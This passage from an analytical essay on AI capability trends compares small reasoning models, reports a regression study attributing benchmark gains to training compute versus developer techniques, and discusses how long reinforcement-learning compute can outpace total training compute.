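| Benchmark | MobileLLM-R1, 950 million | Qwen3, 600 million |
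|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.5 | 11.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 19.9 | 14.9 |

MobileLLM-R1 and Qwen3-0.6B are about equal overall, although MobileLLM-R1 was trained on 4.2 trillion tokens and Qwen3-0.6B on 36 trillion. By the 6ND rule (6 × parameters × tokens), training took about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP for MobileLLM-R1 and 1.3 × 10²³ for Qwen3-0.6B, so MobileLLM-R1 used less than a fifth of the compute despite having more parameters.

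The MobileLLM-R1 team had spent years improving the design of small networks and choosing data by how much each source helped with mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Reinforcement learning came last, after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, and the essay's author argues that it can only strengthen patterns the base model can already represent. MobileLLM-R1 is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn some mathematics with modest compute, but poor evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible. Its training was also far from minimal, using over 4,000 tokens per parameter.

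### How much of the difference compute explains

Individual releases can support almost any conclusion, so Mertens and colleagues looked for a pattern in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term covers advances that all developers share, and the developer term covers a company's own advantage, or "secret sauce". The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

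Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and developers' own techniques explained 14%. About 47% was specific to individual models and may reflect fine-tuning, specialization or luck. Compute efficiency differed more than 40-fold between some models from the same company.

Compute mattered much more for the best models, where it accounted for 80–90% of performance. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 on the formula's logarithmic scale. Greater compute added 2.9, shared advances 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3. GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute, which accounts for the remaining −1.3.

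That shortfall may come from the high estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. If the model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and everything else stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to about 1.9, and the shortfall would almost disappear. Compute would still account for about three quarters of the increase. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models that depended on these outside estimates, and scale remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

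However, the study cannot measure what reinforcement learning has added since 2024, because Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, for which they had no data on the compute used for each answer. When they included the ten reasoning models, scale was still the largest factor at the frontier but mattered less.

The training compute needed to reach a fixed, modest level of ability has fallen sharply. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers during the study, and nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls about 60-fold a year, though the figure depends on subjective weights. Such figures can include the benefits of distillation. Mertens and colleagues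 count teacher models among the techniques that make a developer efficient, but their measure of a model's compute covers only its own parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the teacher's compute. The evidence for growth without scale is therefore strongest for capabilities that a larger model has already reached.

### Larger open models and models with images

Moonshot's Kimi models allow a rough comparison of progress with and without more parameters. Kimi K2 and K2.5 have the same language network, with about a trillion parameters. The index score rose from 140.6 for K2 in July 2025 to 148.2 for K2.5 in January 2026, a rate of 14 points a year, which is the same as the frontier trend. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, reached 157.3 in July 2026, a rate of almost 20 points a year since K2.5.

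Progress was rapid at a fixed parameter count and faster when the count grew. But the step at a fixed count roughly doubled pretraining compute, and K3 may have benefited from many changes other than its size. A trillion parameters also does not necessarily require an enormous training run, since K2 uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

The index gives no clear sign that adding images makes a model more capable in general. K2.5, Moonshot's first model in this series trained on images, scored 2.1 points above the text-only Kimi K2 Thinking. But the frontier normally rises about 3 points in 12 weeks, the gap between the two models, and K2.5 had twice as much pretraining as K2 Thinking. GLM-5.2, a text-only model from June 2026, scored 152.0, which is 3.8 points above K2.5, a model almost five months older, and 5.7 points below Claude Opus 4.8, which accepts images and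 came out in May.

A text-only model can therefore score higher than one multimodal model and lower than another. These models come from different companies with different data and budgets, and the index doesn't test only text. The padding experiment is much better evidence on this question because it compares matched pairs of models.

### How long reinforcement learning can grow faster than total compute

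Because reinforcement learning started from a small share of total compute, developers could expand it quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as it had used for o1's four months earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that this pace could not last much more than a year. Once reinforcement learning takes about as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year.

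Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. If reinforcement learning starts at a share s of pretraining compute, and pretraining grows fourfold a year, the two become equal after t years, where

s × 1,000^t = 4^t

Starting from a share of 10%, compute for reinforcement learning would reach equality in about five months, and from a share of 1%, in about ten months. After that, it would grow about 1.6-fold every four months instead of tenfold. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to performance, performance gains from added compute would then be only a fifth as fast.

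Estimates of reinforcement learning's initial compute, as a share of pretraining compute, are uncertain. Epoch AI put the share at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, based on an estimate that the model generated 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's later account implies that R1-Zero generated no more than about 210 billion, although R1 went through further training. The share was below 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but both had first trained on reasoning written by other models. Epoch AI's estimates assume a share between 10% and 100% for Grok 4 and between 1% and 100% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These ranges are too wide to show when, or whether, a leading model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

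*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Capability scores give an indirect check on this prediction. On Epoch AI's index, the leading score rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both rates are about 15 points a year, so progress had not slowed by then.

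The projection was about compute, so this does not refute it. Epoch AI said that better data and methods might keep reasoning models improving after the growth in compute slowed. Leading developers may also have started from a smaller share than Epoch AI assumed, or expanded their total training compute enough to make up the difference.
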